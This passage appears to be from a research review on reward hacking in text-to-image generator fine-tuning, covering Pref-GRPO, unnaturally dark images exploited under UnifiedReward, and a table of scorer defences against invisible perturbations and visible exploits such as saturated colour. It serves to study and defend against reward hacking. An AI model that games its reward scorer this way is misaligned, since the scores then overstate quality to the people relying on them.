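Wang, Li and colleagues report that Pref-GRPO reduced reward hacking and raised the overall score on their own benchmark, UniGenBench, by 5.84%. Gemini 2.5 Pro does the scoring on that benchmark, so the gain doesn't measure what viewers prefer. The team also found that ordinary training on UnifiedReward produced unnaturally dark pictures, so a remedy aimed only at bright colour would miss some exploits. The main drawback is the number of comparisons, because a group of 24 pictures contains 276 pairs but needs only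 24 separate scores.

### Robust scorers in generator training

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a text-to-image generator on a scorer made robust by adversarial training against small perturbations, by gradient regularisation or by a certificate. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists remedies for reward hacking, including better clipping of updates, training on real data, new samplers and artefact detectors, but none uses such a scorer. One entry, SoliReward, is a more robust reward model for video, but its robustness is to errors in human labels. The survey concentrates on GRPO, so it could have missed an experiment with direct reward fine-tuning, where robust gradients would probably matter most.

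The experiments closest to fine-tuning a generator on an adversarially trained scorer each do only part of this. RSA-FT trains the generator on the worst score among slight variations of each picture but leaves the scorer unchanged. Kawar and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier to guide a diffusion model but did not fine-tune the model.

The table shows how far each metric defence might carry over to generator training. Entries marked "inference" follow from how the defence works, and nobody appears to have tested them there.

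| Metric defence | Does it block invisible perturbations? | Does it affect visible exploits? | Has anyone tried it in generator training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing the image before scoring | Often against fixed attacks, much less against adaptive ones | No. Saturated colour and malformed hands survive mild blur or compression (inference) | No known fine-tuning run. Liu, Gong and colleagues averaged CLIP scores over altered copies while searching a frozen generator |
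| Training the scorer to have smaller gradients | Partly. Iterated attacks still raise scores | No. A scorer can have small gradients and still favour vivid colour (inference) | Not on the scorer. RSA-FT penalises steep scores at the generator's own pictures |
| Adversarial training | It depends on the metric: almost completely for KonCept, not at all for TReS | Not if the training images contain only small perturbations (inference) | Not with small perturbations. Mao and colleagues retrained PickScore on the generator's pictures |
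| Layers that preserve distances | Partly for Linearity and KonCept, not for TReS | No (inference) | No known example |
| Median smoothing with a certificate | Yes, but only for changes far smaller than 4/255 per pixel value | No. Visible changes are much larger than the certified size (inference) | No known fine-tuning run. Shumitskaya and colleagues adjusted single images to raise a smoothed metric |
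| Robust image encoders | Largely when judging content, weakly when judging fine damage | Probably not saturation. The effect on malformed hands is unclear (inference) | No known fine-tuning run. *CLIPAG* used a robust encoder with existing ways of generating pictures |
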